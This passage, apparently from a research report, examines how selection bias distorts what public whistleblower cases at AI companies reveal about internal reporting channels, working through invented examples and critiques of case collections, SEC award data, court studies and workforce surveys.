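The poor channel fails five times as often as the good one, but both look like disasters to a newspaper reader. With so few known cases, it is also hard to tell a failure rate of 87% among them from one of 98%. With seven known cases from each company, all seven would be failures 38% of the time for the good channel and 89% of the time for the poor one. An unbroken run of failures is therefore only modest evidence that a channel is bad.

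The formula is easier to understand as odds, the number of failures for each success. The odds of failure among public cases are the true odds multiplied by f/s. In the example, f/s is 60 because an unresolved concern is 60 times as likely to become public as a resolved one. The good channel has one failure for every nine successes, so its public cases have 60 failures for every nine successes, which is the 87%. The poor channel has one failure for every success, so its public odds are 60 to one.

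Working backwards means dividing by f/s, which outsiders don't know. Suppose a reader knew that exactly 87% of a company's public cases were failures. The company would resolve about 47% of concerns if f/s is 6, 90% if it is 60, and about 99% if it is 600.

A company can lower the share of failures among its publicly known cases without handling concerns any better. If the company with the good channel began publishing one in five of its resolved concerns, outsiders would read about 36 successes and six failures, and the share of failures would drop from 87% to 14%. The company with the poor channel could do the same and lower its share to 60%. Publishing more is good, but it makes the share misleading for comparing a company that publishes its successes with one that doesn't.

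The visibility rate f is also an average, and some failures are far more visible than others. Suppose employees suffered retaliation in 20 of the poor channel's 100 failures, and 75% of those cases become public, compared with about 19% of the other 80. There would then be 15 public cases of each kind, and readers would conclude that half of all failures involve retaliation, when only 20% do.

### Patterns that selection creates

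The same process can make public cases appear to share a cause or a result. AIWI reports that in all six cases it documents with named whistleblowers, the employee tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed. This doesn't show that going public works, because an employee who went public and achieved nothing is much less likely to end up in a collection of case studies. People remember whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research, partly because the disclosures had consequences.

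Political scientists have known about this mistake for decades. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested a popular theory that repressing organised labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had grown fast while tightly controlling workers. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, because many slow-growing countries repressed their workers too.

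Specialists on East Asia made the same mistake, although they didn't choose countries by growth rate. They studied the region they knew, where growth happened to be unusually high, and within that region repression and growth did go together. Geddes points out that choosing cases by region amounted to choosing them by growth. Newspaper readers are in much the same position, since they don't set out to read only about failures.

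### What a count of cases adds

The number of public cases does separate the two invented companies: about 7 against about 30. Outsiders could use it to estimate how many concerns each company failed to resolve, but only if they knew f, and they would also need N to turn that estimate into a resolution rate. Without those numbers, the same count can describe very different companies:

| Invented company | Concerns raised | Resolution rate | f | Expected public cases |
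|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 30% | about 7 |
| B | 200 | 50% | 6.4% | about 7 |
| C | 45 | 50% | 30% | about 7 |

A company that handles concerns badly can have as few publicly known cases as one that handles them well. Its staff may seldom talk to outsiders, it may be smaller, or its staff may notice fewer problems or report fewer of them internally.

### Why trends mislead

A rise in public cases over time could mean companies are handling concerns worse, employees are raising more of them, or the same failures have become easier to see. Greater visibility can even hide an improvement. Suppose a company's resolution rate goes from 50% to 75% while f goes from 10% to 30%, with 200 concerns a year throughout and s still at 0.5%. Public cases rise from about 10 to about 16 a year, even though failures fall from 100 to 50.

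The visibility of internal concerns at AI companies has changed a great deal. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms in May 2024, by which time they had bound more than 500 former employees, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that nearly $2 million was at stake for Daniel Kokotajlo. When a company drops terms like these, people can talk about things that happened years earlier. A chart of concerns by publication date would then show many in the year the terms were dropped and few in the years when the problems occurred.

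Press attention has grown too. A few years earlier, a resignation like Jacob Coxon's might have interested a few hundred people who already knew of the researcher. When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his posts about leaving reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Within a month, he was due to testify to the New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

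Other changes probably make failures harder to see. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories about the company into a special version of ChatGPT that can search staff messages and internal documents. The system identifies possible sources of a leak by finding files or channels that contain the published information and listing who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but employees who have read about the tool may decide not to call a reporter. And if a company catches and fires a leaker, the public may learn about the dismissal instead of the concern.

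The effect of new legal protection is harder to predict. California's whistleblower provisions for AI employees took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Employees who feel safer may raise more concerns, which increases N. They may also take unresolved concerns to the state, which keeps such reports confidential, instead of to a journalist, so more whistleblowing could produce fewer news stories. The effect may also be small. LawAI notes that the law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A change in the number of public cases during 2026 is therefore poor evidence of whether the law is working.

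AIWI claims a trend, noting that its sixteen anonymous cases from a single year outnumber all the named cases it documented across nearly a decade. This comparison can't establish that anonymous disclosure has become more common, though it may well have, since there is more to disclose and more reason to hide. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, so the totals partly reflect its choices. Its six named cases include people from Facebook, Google, Tesla and Microsoft but leave out Leopold Aschenbrenner and Robert Gruendel, who both made detailed public allegations about safety or security. Some of the anonymous cases, such as the one about delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres, are not obviously safety concerns. A better test would apply one definition and one search method to every year, and estimate how press interest had changed.

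### Comparing companies

In AIWI's catalogue, seven of the sixteen anonymous cases are about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. (AIWI's own summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI.) These counts are not a reliable ranking of the companies.

The expected number of public failures at a company is N(1 − q)f, and all three terms differ between companies. A company with more staff will have more concerns, other things being equal. Reporters have spent years building up sources at OpenAI, and stories about Elon Musk attract readers, so a failure at OpenAI or one of Musk's companies is easier to get into print than the same failure at a little-known firm. Past departures also make failures easier to report, because former employees can talk more freely and often keep in touch with people still inside.

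The counts are still some evidence about failure rates. OpenAI has seven times as many cases as Anthropic, so if both had the same failure rate, (1 − q), N times f would have to be about seven times as high at OpenAI, apart from chance. That difference is large but not absurd, and chance could explain much of the gap because Anthropic has only one case. If OpenAI had twice the staff and three times the press coverage per employee, those differences would explain most of the gap.

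None of the sixteen cases is about Google DeepMind. This could mean that managers there resolve concerns well, that reporters have fewer contacts there, or that staff are afraid to talk. Some people who worked there have been willing to speak publicly. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the thirteen current and former employees who signed a June 2024 open letter asking for "A Right to Warn" about advanced AI came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But signing a letter about the industry's secrecy rules is different from disclosing how one's own managers handled a complaint.

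A bad company can be more likely than a good one to have no public cases. Suppose employees raise 40 concerns at each of two companies. The good company resolves 90% of them, and each unresolved concern has a 30% chance of becoming public. The bad one resolves half, but its staff are so frightened that each unresolved concern has only a 2% chance of becoming public. If resolved concerns each have a 0.5% chance of becoming public at both companies, the good company has about a 20% chance of having no public cases, and the bad one has about a 60% chance. The absence of public cases therefore isn't a good sign unless there are other reasons to think that staff felt free to talk.

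### Concerns that nobody raises

The cases outsiders never see include both concerns that the company resolved and concerns that employees never raised. In the example, the good channel has about seven public cases and 193 that outsiders never hear about, 179 of which the company resolved. A company's defenders could argue that most unseen cases are successes like these, so a full count would improve its reputation. But those 200 cases leave out the concerns that employees kept to themselves, which the company resolved only if it noticed the problems some other way.

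Suppose employees at the company with the good channel had another 300 concerns that they told nobody about. The channel still resolves 90% of what it receives, but that is 180 out of 500 concerns, or 36%. At the company with the poor channel, suppose only 20 concerns went unraised. It resolves 100 out of 220, or 45%. The company with the better channel now looks worse because more of its employees' concerns went unraised. These numbers are again invented, and measuring how common silence is takes surveys, but the example shows that counting unseen cases does not necessarily make a company look better.

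When an employee speaks out and suffers for it, most colleagues become more reluctant to do the same, according to BRINK News' *Where Were the Whistleblowers When You Need Them?*. This can happen even if the company didn't intend it or didn't retaliate. After OpenAI fired the safety executive who had opposed its erotica plan, it denied any connection, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that staff draw a lesson from how hard it is for anyone in that position to prove retaliation. An employee deciding whether to speak up has about as little evidence of why someone was fired as the public does, and much more to lose. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 said they feared a similar effect, according to the Associated Press.

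A chilling effect can make a company look better to the public while its actual problems get worse. Suppose 250 concerns arise at a company each year, and it resolves half of those it receives. If employees raise 80% of their concerns, the company receives 200, and about 30 become public. After the firing of a colleague frightens employees, they raise only 40%, so the company receives 100 and about 15 become public. An executive could sincerely present the drop in public cases as progress, even though 50 problems that the company would have fixed now remain.

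Fear of managers can produce leaks as well as silence, because some employees who say nothing inside the company go straight to a reporter. Some unvoiced concerns also aren't real problems. A five-minute conversation would often have shown the employee that a colleague had already run the test or that the risk was smaller than it looked. Frightened staff probably skip those conversations first and still raise the worst problems, which are also the hardest to solve. The share of raised concerns that the company resolves may then fall even if its managers handle each one exactly as before.

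## What known cases can and cannot show

People arguing over whether employees can trust internal channels often cite four findings about whistleblowers. Two come from collections of well-known cases, one from a government award programme and one from court decisions. In all four, people entered the sample partly because of how their cases turned out, so the findings support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

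### Going public and getting results

AIWI reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact" among the six named whistleblowers in its collection. The six are Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, Shane Jones of Microsoft, Daniel Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen. AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact, along with product changes and greater openness about policy. But the collection includes only publicly known whistleblowers, and a publicly known case has already brought the company some scrutiny, so nearly any case that qualified for the collection would also count as having an impact.

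Some of the six can point to major company changes as well as scrutiny. Google dropped a censored search engine it was secretly building for China after Poulson resigned over it, and Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million Teslas. In Jones's case, Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator that had produced violent and sexualised pictures, but never took it off the market. AIWI says it is uncertain how effective the companies' changes were.

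AIWI asks readers to pass the collection on to people inside AI companies who may be deciding whether to speak up. An engineer in that position needs to know how likely going public is to achieve anything, which can't be estimated from six people who became well known. The collection is more useful for showing what can go wrong. For example, Krupski won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he still can't find work.

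AIWI also found that in most of the cases, people went to regulators or legislators after internal channels had failed to deal with the problem. Selection nearly guarantees this pattern too, however good the channels are. An employee whose manager fixes a problem has little reason to call a regulator, so most people who do go outside will have either used internal channels without success or never tried them. The finding also doesn't show that internal failure usually leads to external reporting. In the Australian study of public sector workers, 90% of whistleblowing never left the organisation.

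It is unclear how many of the six tried internal channels. When AIWI announced the collection, it said that the people in the named cases went to internal channels first, but its table lists two of the six, Haugen and Kokotajlo, as external only. On the collection's main page, AIWI says only that a majority reported internally first, which fits the table. But Kokotajlo says he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, in person to put more effort into safety, so his classification depends on whether that conversation counts as an internal report.

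Deciding that a channel failed also requires the company's account. AIWI invited all the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact any of the companies. That is reasonable for collecting people's stories, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company ignored a warning or considered it and disagreed. AIWI writes that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in each of five anonymous cases it highlights. In one of them, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and engineers expressed concern internally. AIWI's summary does not describe how Anthropic's managers responded, so readers cannot use it to judge the channel.

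### Famous whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) wanted to help governments design an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on a typical case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news articles and academic work.

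They found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 clearly did, and the sources did not settle the matter for another three. The lower bound assumes that none of those three suffered retaliation, and the upper bound assumes that all three did. These bounds account only for information missing from the 30 files. Drawing the cases at random made the sample representative of the two lists, but the lists cover notable whistleblowers, who may not be representative of whistleblowers in general.

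Beri and Baker write that their sample contains only people whose tips succeeded, and cite Geddes on the error of choosing cases by their outcome. They say they would ideally have included tips that achieved nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported. To partly compensate, they compared each whistleblower's first and last attempts, since many had failed several times before succeeding, and collected what they could about colleagues who knew of the problem and kept quiet. The information on colleagues was too thin to publish as separate fields.

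Beri and Baker also warn that fame distorts particular results. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, but Beri and Baker think the share among all whistleblowers is probably different, because newspapers can tell a story more easily when it has a named hero.

Beri and Baker do not extend this reasoning to retaliation, though anonymity affects retaliation because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify. To use invented figures, if 65% of named whistleblowers and 15% of anonymous ones suffered retaliation, the overall rate in a sample with 13% anonymous whistleblowers would be about 58%, close to what Beri and Baker found. If half of all whistleblowers were anonymous, the true rate would be 40%. This calculation leaves out another likely source of bias, that punishment makes a whistleblower's story more newsworthy. The true rate could well be lower than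 the sample's, but working out how much lower would require surveys of employees who never became known.

Beri and Baker defend their other results by pointing out that some match studies that did not start from famous cases. One such result is that whistleblowers move towards outside bodies as they keep trying. In their sample, half of first tips went outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of last tips. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found a similar shift among callers to the British advice line.

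The match is weaker than it looks. Hardly anybody becomes a famous whistleblower by telling only a manager, so the last tips in a list of famous cases have to be mostly external. And although the direction agrees, the share going outside was already half at the first attempt among the famous whistleblowers, while among the British callers it reached half only at the fourth, which very few people made. Using the famous cases to estimate how often employees skip internal channels would probably give a figure that is much too high.

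The second match concerns motives. At least 87% of the sample appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that integrity, justice and altruism were their leading motives. Beri and Baker note that everyone in that study had sued under a law that entitles them to a share of any money recovered. They find the result more striking because people with a large sum at stake still gave moral reasons. That is fair, but these people had also reached the public record by suing, and employees who sue may differ from those who complain once and move on. The two samples could therefore agree only because both leave out the same people.

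The sample shows what happens to whistleblowers better than how often it happens. Retaliation ranged from harassment, the most common form, to dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. A government planning an AI whistleblower office can prepare for all of these without knowing their frequency. The sample is less helpful on what stops people from reporting, because no list includes the people whom fear stopped. At least 43% of the whistleblowers in the sample had feared retaliation, but all of them reported anyway.

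### People who won awards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws against investment fraud, pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. Advocates of better internal channels often cite SEC data as showing that three-quarters of recipients reported internally first, and infer that internal channels failed most of them.

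The original figure is narrower. The SEC (2022) reported that about 60% of the 108 people who received awards in fiscal year 2021 were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. That is at least 49 people, or about 45% of all recipients, and an unknown number of the 49 had not reported internally themselves.

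The SEC's percentage also doesn't show how often internal channels fail. It is the share of award winners who had used a channel, but an employee or a regulator wants to know the share of people using a channel whom it failed. Those 49 people could have come from 500 employees who reported serious fraud internally or from 50,000. Roughly one in ten would have ended up with an SEC award in the first case and one in a thousand in the second, yet the SEC's percentage would be the same.

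The internal channel also worked for some award winners who had used it. One recipient in 2021 got more than $28 million after an internal report that prompted the company to start its own investigation. The SEC (2024) later awarded more than $37 million to someone who kept reporting misconduct internally until the employer investigated and turned itself in. The need to persist doesn't reflect well on the employer, but the internal reports had their intended result. By contrast, the recipient of the largest award in 2021, $114 million, had repeatedly reported internally before going to the SEC, and suffered serious personal and professional hardship. The recipients of the $28 million and the $114 million could both count towards the same 75%.

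Award winners are also a small and unusual group. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Excluding those two people's tips, that is about one award for every 300 tips, but the ratio is rough because awards usually come years after the tip. The SEC can also pay more to people who reported internally first. This gives employees who hope for an award a reason to report internally, and applicants a reason to mention that they did, so the figure may not apply to AI employees who have no prospect of an award.

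The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) noted that, among insiders who received SEC awards, a larger share than before had gone to the SEC without reporting internally. Employees may have been losing faith in internal channels, but the shift could also reflect which old cases the SEC finished in 2021. The SEC gave awards to more people that year than in all previous years combined, and they had sent in their tips at various times over several years.

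Nobody can check whether the trend continued, because the SEC stopped publishing the figure. *Going Darker*, a law review article on the programme's transparency, says every annual report included the share of recipients who first reported internally until the SEC left it out for fiscal year 2022. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives the share of recipients who were insiders (62%) but also omits the share who first reported internally. People who quote the three-quarters figure in arguments about AI companies in 2026 are relying on awards from five years earlier.

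Companies might worry that large awards tempt employees to bypass compliance departments and go straight to the government. The figure is good evidence on this question, because it shows that most insiders who won awards in 2021 had either raised their concerns internally first or believed the company already knew.

### People who went to court

*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, examines American court decisions from 2010 to 2018 about employees who said their company had retaliated against them for reporting financial wrongdoing. In the 102 decisions where it was clear whom the employee had told, 91% of employees had reported only internally, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both. Kohn and two of his co-authors work at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and that announced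 the result in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024).

That title is accurate, but it doesn't support Kohn and colleagues' conclusion that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation" than people who go to the government. Most drivers in road accidents are sober because most drivers are sober, not because drinking makes driving safer. In the same way, if nearly all employees who report something report it internally, nearly all retaliation cases will involve internal reports, even if reporting internally is safer.

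Suppose 10,000 employees reported wrongdoing over the period. Of the 102 court cases, about 93 involved people who had reported only internally and about nine involved people who had gone to the government, with or without an internal report. Which group was more likely to end up in such a case depends on how the 10,000 divide:

| Share who reported only internally | Chance of appearing in a case: internal only | Chance of appearing in a case: went to the government | More likely to appear |
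|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.45% | Internal reporters, by 2.6 times |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% | About equal |
| 95% | 1.0% | 1.8% | External reporters, by 1.8 times |

If 95% of reports are internal, people who went to the government are about twice as likely to appear in a retaliation case as people who reported internally, the reverse of what Kohn and colleagues conclude. The 95% figure is invented. An estimate based on the Australian study would be 90%, which makes the two groups about equally likely to appear, but that study covered public sector workers in another country.

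Appearing in a court decision is also different from suffering retaliation. To appear in one, an employee has to find a lawyer, sue, and not settle before a judge writes an opinion. People who went to the government may be more or less willing to do this than those who didn't. The court or agency found illegal retaliation in only 19 of the 102 cases. Eighteen of those involved internal reports alone and one involved both kinds, so there are too few cases to say anything firm about the difference.

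The law also affects who appears in the sample. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, one of the two laws in the study, protects only employees who have reported to the SEC. After that, someone who had told only their boss could still sue under the other law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not under Dodd-Frank. A study of successful Dodd-Frank cases after 2018 would find no one who had reported only internally, even if companies were treating such employees exactly as before.

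Kohn and colleagues may still be right that internal reporting is riskier, because people can report to the SEC anonymously, and an employer that doesn't know who reported it can't punish that person. But the court data can't establish this. Kohn and colleagues' main recommendation, that Congress should restore Dodd-Frank protection for internal reporters, doesn't depend on which kind of reporting is riskier. If nine in ten people who go to court over retaliation reported only internally, a law that excludes internal reporters leaves out most of the people who need it.

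### What a single case proves

A single well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible, which is useful to know when a company has designed a process to rule it out. It can also show how the failure happened. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that good test results had outweighed the testers' unease. Any AI company could check whether its own launches work the same way without knowing how often testers' doubts turn out to be correct.

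A single case can reveal a great deal about how a company treats other employees when it exposes a rule rather than one decision. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, the important discovery was the agreement itself, because the company had been asking other departing employees to sign the same terms. If a manager lost his temper with one engineer, outsiders would learn much less about how the company treated everyone else.

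A single case can also refute a universal claim. In the memo OpenAI released after the October firings, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. One proven example would make that false, however many concerns OpenAI had handled well. The known dismissals don't settle the question because the reasons for them are disputed. Likewise, anyone who claims that internal reporting never achieves anything has to account for the employer that reported itself to the SEC.

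Finally, documented cases give a minimum count of valid concerns that went unaddressed. If the leaked account of the warnings about monitoring at OpenAI is accurate, executives there left at least one such concern unaddressed before the Hugging Face break-in. Concerns that were resolved without publicity don't lower that count. Each further case raises the minimum, provided nobody counts the same events twice, which is easy to do when one dispute produces a leak, an open letter and a congressional inquiry.

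A minimum count reveals little about the failure rate. The invented company that resolved 90% of its 200 concerns is more than 99.9% likely to have at least one public failure, so a single failure in the news doesn't distinguish it from a much worse company. But one documented failure would be good reason to doubt a company's claim that it mishandled only one concern in 10,000. If that claim were true and its employees had raised 200 concerns, the chance of even one failure would be about 2%.

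How much a case proves also depends on who has examined it. A court has at least heard both sides, as in Krupski's two cases, while an anonymous account in a newspaper may rest on one person's memory of a meeting. A detailed account is easier to check than a vague one, but it may still be false.

### The concerns that matter most

A critic could accept everything so far and still think that the visible cases deserve most of the attention. Companies receive many minor concerns, such as a late document or a confusing access rule, and mishandling a few of them hardly matters. Concerns about a model that could help someone build a weapon are much rarer, but mishandling even one could be catastrophic. If the grave concerns are the ones that go unresolved and reach the newspapers, the public is seeing the cases that matter, and a high overall resolution rate is falsely reassuring.

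This is a strong argument, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose employees raise 180 minor concerns and 20 grave ones, and the company resolves 95% of the minor ones but only 40% of the grave ones:

| | Minor | Grave | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Resolved | 171 | 8 | 179 |
| Unresolved | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Resolution rate | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

The company could truthfully announce that it resolves nearly 90% of concerns, even though it fails to resolve 12 of the 20 that involve potentially serious harm. If each of these grave concerns counts as much as 100 minor ones, the weighted resolution rate falls to about 45%. Such a gap is plausible because grave concerns often cost the most to act on. But executives may also take grave concerns more seriously than complaints about paperwork, and outsiders don't know which effect is larger.

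Selection bias remains even among grave concerns. Suppose another company received 120 grave concerns and resolved 90% of them. It would also leave 12 unresolved, and if each were equally likely to become public, readers would see about as many failures as at the first company. The second company's channel is much better, but far more goes wrong there.

That difference matters little to the people who would be hurt, because 12 unaddressed hazards are about as dangerous at one company as at the other. The second company dealt with 108 others, but that doesn't reduce the harm if one of the remaining 12 causes a disaster. The critic is therefore right that the number of grave failures is a better guide to the danger than the resolution rate, and public cases give at least a minimum for that number. But someone deciding whether to replace the channel needs the rate. Managers at the first company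 are mishandling most of the serious warnings they get. At the second, asking why employees find so many serious problems would probably do more good than replacing the channel.

The company could reply that a concern can be both grave and mistaken. Suppose it had looked into eight of the 12 apparent failures, found no real danger, and explained why. It would then have dealt properly with 16 of the 20 grave concerns, or 80% rather than 40%. If the eight employees remained unconvinced and went to the press, outsiders would still count all 12 as failures.

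Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) ran a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud and found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but also to more claims without merit. Those claims made participants who played prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect of protection. The experiment suggests that a reporting channel can lose its value if too many of the reports it receives are wrong. It can't show how many concerns at AI companies are mistaken, because a researcher who risks a well-paid job to complain about a safety test has different incentives from someone playing a game in a laboratory.

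Public disputes are especially hard to classify. According to the Associated Press, Balesni believes that OpenAI fired him and his two colleagues for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, while OpenAI said in a public post that it needs "a high degree of trust" to do its work. Counting the firings as three grave failures would mean accepting the researchers' account over the company's, and leaving them out would do the reverse, so an honest count would put them in a separate category until there is better evidence.

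Companies shouldn't decide alone which concerns were mistaken, since they have a stake in the answer. The outcome isn't a reliable test either. If an engineer correctly warns that a launch has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster, 19 out of 20 such launches will still go fine. To judge whether the warning was sound, a reviewer has to look at what the engineer and the managers knew at the time of the decision.

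## How surveys reach people who never became known

Press reports, award lists and court decisions start from people whose cases went far enough to leave a record. Researchers who study whistleblowing can avoid this by surveying a broad sample of employees, whether or not they have ever complained. They ask employees if they have seen wrongdoing at work within a set period, such as the past two years. They then ask those who have how serious it was, whether they reported it, whom they told and what happened next. An employee whose manager quickly fixed the problem counts as much as one who ended up in court, and employees who kept quiet are counted too.

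In *Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1996) reviewed the research on two popular beliefs, that whistleblowers are cranks and that most of them suffer for speaking up. They argued that myths survived partly because scholars in different fields had not combined their findings. The choice of people to study probably contributed too. In *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, Brown (2008) notes that earlier Australian work relied on high-profile cases or on people who had volunteered, and that their stories were almost all bleak.

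### People who asked for help

In the early 1990s, the American magazine Parade ran a short article about whistleblowers that included the toll-free number of a support service in Maryland, and nearly 1,000 people called. The man who ran the service shared their phone numbers with the sociologist Joyce Rothschild. These callers became the basis of her sample, she said in an interview (Joshi 2005, *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*). Her 1999 study with Terance Miethe is still one of the best-known sources on retaliation.

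Rothschild told Joshi that the research covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers", who had seen wrongdoing and said nothing. Employers had fired 69% of the whistleblowers who reported internally and about 84% of those who went outside, or forced them to resign or retire. Vandekerckhove and Phillips give a smaller number of whistleblowers for the 1999 study, 293 who chose to fill in a survey or talk by phone.

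To get into this sample, a whistleblower generally had to read about a support service, call it, and later agree to talk to researchers. Someone whose boss had thanked them and fixed the problem would have had little reason to call. The 69% therefore applies to whistleblowers who needed support, and many others may never have needed any.

Dozens of strangers write each year to Brian Martin, an Australian academic who has advised whistleblowers for decades. In *Research that whistleblowers want*, Martin (2014) says that at least 90% of them have already spoken up and suffered reprisals. He also says that they are "not typical" and that he sees no obvious way to compensate for the bias. He thinks private sector employees are under-represented, perhaps because they have so little legal protection that they see no point in seeking outside help.

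Martin adds that his colleagues at Whistleblowers Australia, a volunteer support group, hear similar stories, and that media and research accounts match them. But all these sources tend to miss people whose cases went well. Martin says the stories are often extreme and recommends surveys to put them in context.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied a British advice line, and they write that their sample is also very likely biased towards failure, since people have no reason to call if raising the concern worked. They believe the bias is smaller than in studies of court cases or press reports, and about the same as in Rothschild and Miethe's study. They didn't measure this, but the ranking is reasonable because a phone call takes far less effort than a lawsuit.

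Their retaliation figures also cover only 331 of the 868 callers who had raised a concern, because the advisers' notes didn't record how management treated the rest. After the first attempt to raise the concern, managers had dismissed 29% of those 331 callers, taken some other reprisal against 64%, and supported 7%. Dismissals and other reprisals add up to 93%, but the share among all 868 may be much lower, because the advisers took notes in order to give advice and may have left out management's response when there was none to report. It could be anywhere from about 35%, if none of the other 537 callers suffered a reprisal, to 97%, if all of them did. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that these 537 mainly phoned because their report had achieved nothing, so the true rate is probably closer to the lower figure.

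Some researchers deliberately choose people by outcome. In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki studied what people lose when they leave their role because they spoke up. They recruited through advocacy groups and personal contacts, surveyed 92 whistleblowers and interviewed 58. Among those who gave details of their earnings, 67% had lost income. Choosing participants this way is sensible for learning what support such people need. Kenny and Fotaki warn that their participants may be better connected than most, so the study may understate these losses. But the 67% isn't the chance that an employee who speaks up will lose income, because everyone in the study had already left the role in which they spoke up.

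### Surveying a whole workforce

Brown and his colleagues carried out the most detailed workforce survey in Australia in 2006 and 2007. They received answers from 7,663 officials in 118 agencies of the federal government and three states. They listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing, from corruption to waste and bullying, and asked about the previous two years. They then separated "public interest" whistleblowers from people with a purely personal grievance and from people who had reported something as part of their job, such as managers passing on a complaint.

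Of every 1,000 officials who took part:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Had direct evidence of some wrongdoing | 710 |
| Formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they had seen | 280 |
| Were public interest whistleblowers | 120 |
| Took a public interest report to an outside body at any stage | about 12 |
| Took a public interest report to the media at any stage | about 1 at most |

A newspaper reader could therefore have learned directly from at most about one in a hundred whistleblowers. About 84% of whistleblowers first reported up the management chain, and fewer than 10% used a specialist unit inside the agency. Brown estimates that perhaps 1.3% of public interest whistleblowers came to the attention of agencies' whistleblower support programmes, so agencies' records were not much more complete than the newspapers.

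Asked how managers and colleagues had treated them as a result, 78% of the whistleblowers said as well as before or better. The other 22% said they had been treated badly. Of all the whistleblowers, 18% complained of managers and 9% of colleagues, including 5% who complained of both. The bad treatment was mostly things like harassment, heavy scrutiny of their work and ostracism, and very rarely anything that could have led to a criminal conviction.

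Even so, reporting was often unpleasant. Brown and his colleagues estimate that about 62% of whistleblowers suffered more stress because of it, and 43% suffered extreme stress. An agency could truthfully say that it treated most whistleblowers no worse than before, even though many of them found reporting extremely stressful.

In the survey, 63% of the whistleblowers said that their agency had investigated, and 56% of those said that the investigation had improved something. So about 35% of reports led to an improvement the whistleblower knew of. The resolution rate could be higher, since an investigation that properly finds nothing wrong also resolves a concern, and some fixes happen without the employee hearing of them. Callers to the British advice line described much worse results. Among those whose notes covered the point, 84% said that after their first attempt nothing had happened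 or that they had little faith in the investigation.

In Brown's survey, people who reported wrongdoing when reporting wasn't part of their normal duties had mostly the same attitudes to their job and managers as people who didn't report it. This is some evidence against the belief that whistleblowers are cranks. The reporters were slightly more likely to be women and had worked at their agency slightly longer.

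### How common silence is

How often witnesses to wrongdoing stay silent may be the most valuable thing workforce surveys measure. In Brown's survey, 29% of officials who had seen wrongdoing they considered very or extremely serious neither reported it nor did anything else about it. People who didn't report mainly thought nobody would act, or feared reprisals and didn't expect management to protect them.

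A stricter definition gives a much higher rate. Of every 1,000 officials, 710 had evidence of wrongdoing, and 430 of those (61%) made no formal report of the worst of it. But that figure includes trivial matters and problems that somebody handled informally. ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), which uses a 2013 survey of American workers, counts misconduct as resolved if the employee reported it, dealt with it personally, or knew that someone else had addressed it. For example, an engineer who asks a colleague to delete a carelessly shared file, and sees it done, has no need to file a report.

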